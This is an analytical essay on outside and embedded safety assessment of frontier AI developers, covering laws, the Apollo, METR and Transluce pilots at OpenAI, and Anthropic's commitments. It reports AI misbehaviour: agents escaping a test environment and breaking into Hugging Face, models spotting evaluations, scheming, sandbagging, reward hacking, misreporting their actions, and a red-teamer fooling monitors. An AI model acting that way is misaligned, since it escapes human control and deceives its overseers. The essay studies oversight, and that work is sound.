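SB 53 is weaker on testing but legally binding. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks. The law does not require it to hire any, so a company could comply by disclosing that nobody outside had tested the model, although few would want to disclose that.

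Some states also reward outside verification. Connecticut's pilot scheme, enacted in May 2026, offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, Kalkar and colleagues report. Since a favourable report could help them in court, companies have a good reason to take part, but also to look for a lenient verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

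The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist. The December deadline covers only hiring, so a company could meet it long before any auditing took place.

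Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair because each company can choose its auditor. An earlier White House initiative is even harder to assess. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not disclose the document or its testing metrics.

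The European Commission has the strongest existing power to choose a tester against a company's wishes. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a proposal to state explicitly that this includes every level of access a developer gives its own employees. The institute cited METR's warning that its preliminary tests of o3 were "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The Commission can use this power to check whether a company is complying with the law or to investigate a systemic risk, but it does not have to test each model before launch.

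## Extending outside assessment to training and internal use

Even if a regulator could choose the tester, a test just before launch might come too late. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for a long time to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. A tester who gets access two weeks before launch can't undo anything the model has already done.

### Harm before the final test

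In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped a closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, and OpenAI noticed the intrusion more than a week after it began, according to Huxiu's *Agent“越狱”的120小时，与一份“粗制滥造”的真相* (2026).

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from internal use. For example, a model with unintended aims might tamper with its successor's training. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff react to a warning. A tester who receives only a checkpoint learns almost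 nothing about these procedures.

Apollo Research's third reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo reported that when it asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon whether the model was in an evaluation, Gemini wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought".

The Hugging Face incident best supports the point about procedures, because no test of the model would have revealed how long OpenAI would take to notice an attack. Embedded assessors, meaning outside testers who work inside the company, might not have caught the attack sooner, since OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider is likely to get and missed it for over a week. But the assessors could have asked beforehand who was watching the logs.

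METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach. According to Huxiu, OpenAI allowed them six days on site within strict limits, and they had to rely on AI to get through the enormous logs. Assessors who already knew OpenAI's systems would have spent less of that time learning them.

### Assessing a training run

A few days before the attack on Hugging Face, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposed that outsiders examine how a model develops during post-training. Its main concern is scheming. A scheming model could pass every final test if it misbehaved only when it could get away with it and testers could not understand its reasoning well enough to guess what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might be easier to catch. For instance, it might still write openly about pleasing whatever scores its work, before later training removed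 those passages but left the aim.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect halfway through training. Some evidence suggests that training can push models in a worrying direction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI found models can increasingly favour the scorer's preferences over the user's instructions as this training continues.

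The proposal covers three kinds of assessment. The least intrusive is a checkpoint evaluation, in which the assessor tests several checkpoints from the same training run. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the assessor or let the assessor query the checkpoints directly. Direct access is more useful because the assessor can follow up on a strange result.

A data inspection covers the model's training material, including example answers, training tasks, the scoring and records of the model's attempts. A model that schemes in a test Apollo has written may never have done so in training, but if it schemed in training and scored well, the developer has been rewarding it for scheming. The data may also show where the behaviour came from. A single faulty dataset is fairly easy to fix, but a slight pressure spread across hundreds of tasks is much harder to remove.

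In a process review, the developer shares a log of what its staff noticed during training and what they changed in response. For example, staff might see alarming reasoning in the chain of thought and train the model on examples of more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned to write reassuring text without becoming any safer. Only the log would show how often staff had intervened. Such a log would record events like Anthropic's decision to discard three days of Mythos Preview's training.

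Trade secrets are the main obstacle to extending outside assessment to training and internal use. Apollo thinks companies can protect bulky information, such as training data, by keeping it on their own computers and limiting how much can be copied off them. But an assessor who learns an important training method can't forget it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

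Apollo doesn't expect these assessments to delay releases, because they can run alongside training. That seems right for a routine review, though a serious finding could force the company to repeat part of the training. Finding a problem at the end can waste even more work. Huxiu reports that OpenAI gave up on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because of a safety review.

The science lags behind the proposal. Nobody has yet seen a clear case of scheming emerge in ordinary training, so assessors have no such cases to practise on, and there is no agreement on how much corrective training is too much. Apollo wants to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. It also concedes that developers understand their own training far better than outsiders can. Its best argument is that developers' incentives lead them to look hard for faults that make a model less useful, but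 a model that hides its aims well may be perfectly useful until it acts on them.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR tested the companies' models and studied how the companies used and monitored AI internally. It wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

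METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have made it withstand a serious effort to find it or shut it down, but METR expected a deployment that robust to become much more plausible within months.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

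To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside the company, playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, which would have exposed the plan almost immediately. Since the most capable models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, METR judged that it would be very difficult for those models to evade the monitors in the same way. Testing a checkpoint through an API could not have shown how well the monitors worked.

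METR's warning looks reasonable after the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents acted without permission for days before anyone noticed. But one incident is not enough to confirm the trend METR predicted.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which gave METR more freedom than it had under earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information, and any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but the report is probably somewhat gentler than the evidence warrants.

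### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

For its next project of this kind, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, a question that no test of one model could answer. If the speedup is large, dangerous capabilities may arrive before the safeguards for them. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark results, computing power, staffing and Anthropic's own use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

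METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It calculated this using an index that combines many benchmark scores.

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
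| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on work that is harder to score.

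Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because rivals would want to know how Anthropic sped up its research. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself says has several plausible interpretations. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

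The access also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic about how the company's own rules applied. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says she believes it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. METR's uncertainty range runs from well below a doubling to well above one, so its measurement alone can't show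 whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it does give outsiders a reason to ask how Anthropic reached its own answer.

### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators, after details of the Hugging Face attack had become public and Anthropic had announced a plan for its own. Constantin reported that Altman offered them desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found, and described their access as "employee-like". In the principles for outside assessments it published ten days later, OpenAI said only that it might bring assessors into its offices for the most sensitive work.

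On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use.

**Apollo Research** has six people working within OpenAI for four months, a large step up from the three days it had with a near-final GPT-6 Astra. They are looking for subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Apollo will assess four claims in two stages, as Mowshowitz sets out:

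- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

It plans two public reports, one on what training encouraged and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks and reports from the monitors. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for a separate test of the monitors.

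Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The unpaid pilot gives it access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce may not publish results about such models. This restriction removes much of the public benefit of studying internal use. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will still receive the full findings, so people with authority over OpenAI can act on them.

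**Goodfire** will analyse the internal activity of models to monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but counting it as an independent check would be misleading.

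Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail, and the table compares these with what OpenAI offers assessors generally.

| Term | OpenAI's general terms | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
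| Staff interviews | Approved staff; assessors can ask to speak to others | Approved staff; Apollo must tell OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | The published terms provide for none |
| Redaction | OpenAI removes confidential information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |
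| Attestation | Assessors can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learned informally | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff said | The published terms do not mention it |
| Escalation | A procedure for oversight and disputes | The general procedure; Apollo can also explain its limits publicly | OpenAI's contact, then executives and the board committee, or the committee directly |

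The attestation rule could greatly affect what Apollo can report. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the records or if OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, but it is a serious obstacle when Apollo can't see the records that would prove a remark true.

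### The promise of "employee-like access"

OpenAI has kept the physical part of Altman's promise, at least for Transluce, whose staff get a temporary workspace and devices on site. It has partly kept the promise about publication, because assessors can publish after redactions. The pilots clearly fall short on access. Transluce states in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

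Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had a very narrow scope and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

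A large company limits even its own employees' access to its most valuable secrets, so it might be reasonable to withhold the details of a new training method from Apollo. But an employee who notices something odd can usually ask a colleague or search old messages. An assessor who can talk freely only to approved people and see only approved records will find it hard to follow a lead that nobody expected when writing the terms of access.

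By early December, Apollo was also complaining about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model’s training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding.

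That doubt seems well founded, because three of Apollo's four claims are that something did not or does not happen. One clear example would disprove a claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. To support the claim, Apollo would need to see most of that use or a representative sample of it. If Apollo examines one part of one model's training and finds nothing, it can draw a conclusion only about that part. The pilot could therefore uncover a serious problem, but it is poorly suited to showing that OpenAI's models have no such problem.

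OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard for this work. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions, including its AEF-1 standard, but these come from the evaluators' side. A first pilot may also need narrow limits while both sides learn to work safely, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI is giving less than its chief executive promised two months earlier. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but still considers the promise broken. That seems a fair judgement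 for now. If the 2027 assessment gives Transluce much wider access, the November terms will look more like a cautious start.

### The dismissed safety staff

In autumn 2026, before it announced the pilots, OpenAI also fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After OpenAI announced the pilots, he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job. In his view, Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

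OpenAI responds to the charge of retreat as it did to questions about the pilots in general, by saying that access should deepen with experience. NPR's report does not establish that the three people dismissed lost their jobs because of their views on outside assessment. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of leaving AI companies to supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he comes to the case with a clear position.

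Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make the assessors' work harder. Apollo depends on staff who are willing to describe problems, and some may be more cautious after seeing three safety colleagues lose their jobs. Having to tell OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone who is not pre-approved would add to that caution. A confidential way for staff to contact the board committee would help, particularly if they could use it without first telling a manager.

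### What Anthropic has promised and done

Anthropic promised employee-level access before OpenAI did. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in mid-September 2026 that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said funding for such work should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet.

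Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Faculty, the London firm that leads the evaluation work, joined Accenture only in January 2026. Faculty may have the necessary skills, but the arrangement is less independent than Transluce's unpaid pilot.

METR's work is better evidence of what Anthropic will allow in practice. Anthropic let a researcher attack its monitors from the inside and gave METR's team 11 weeks to study its research. Lorica notes that even in the second project, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. That project began before Anthropic made its promise, so it can't show whether the company has kept its word. It does show that Anthropic has allowed outsiders to publish an unwelcome conclusion about its safety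 thresholds, though without most of the best evidence.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet shown that it will give wide access to an independent assessor. Accenture may see almost as much of Anthropic as an employee does, but it earns a great deal of money from Anthropic. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides which records it can see.

### What an open call still offers

An applicant to an open call can't learn as much about a model as an assessor who reads training records and talks to engineers. For questions about scheming or the company's monitoring, OpenAI would probably learn more by widening Apollo's access than by giving 20 new researchers API access. But the first pilots concern alignment and safeguards, and their assessors have little reason to study how a chatbot changes an anxious teenager's behaviour or whether it gives worse advice in Swahili. People who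 know those subjects are unlikely to work for METR or Apollo, and an open call is a cheap way to find them.

Invited researchers can also produce evidence that others can check. If a researcher finds a fault through the ordinary interface and the released model still has it, anybody can try the same prompts. Nobody outside the company can check a training record that Anthropic or OpenAI has redacted in this way. Invited researchers may be less worried about upsetting the company, too. METR needs to return to the same few developers year after year, whereas a university psychologist with one project can usually go back to other work.

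The two kinds of access could support each other. When Transluce found that o3 reported actions it had not taken, it could describe the behaviour but had no training data to help trace the cause. An embedded assessor could follow up such a finding by looking for the training tasks that had rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI would need to pass findings from one group to the other, and the invited researcher would need permission to share unpublished work.

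Apollo's proposal also suggests a different kind of open call, in which researchers submit tests instead of receiving access. OpenAI would run the best ones on checkpoints from throughout a training run and return the results. A small university team could then learn when a behaviour appeared without handling an unreleased model or building a secure environment. The researchers could not follow up on a strange answer and would have to show OpenAI their questions. Those limits may be acceptable for a fixed test of a well-defined behaviour. OpenAI could try this approach on an old training run first, where a leak would do less damage.

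Companies might also treat embedded assessors as a reason not to admit anyone else. But Transluce, which stands to gain from more embedded work, says such assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight, and it supports wider access for other researchers.
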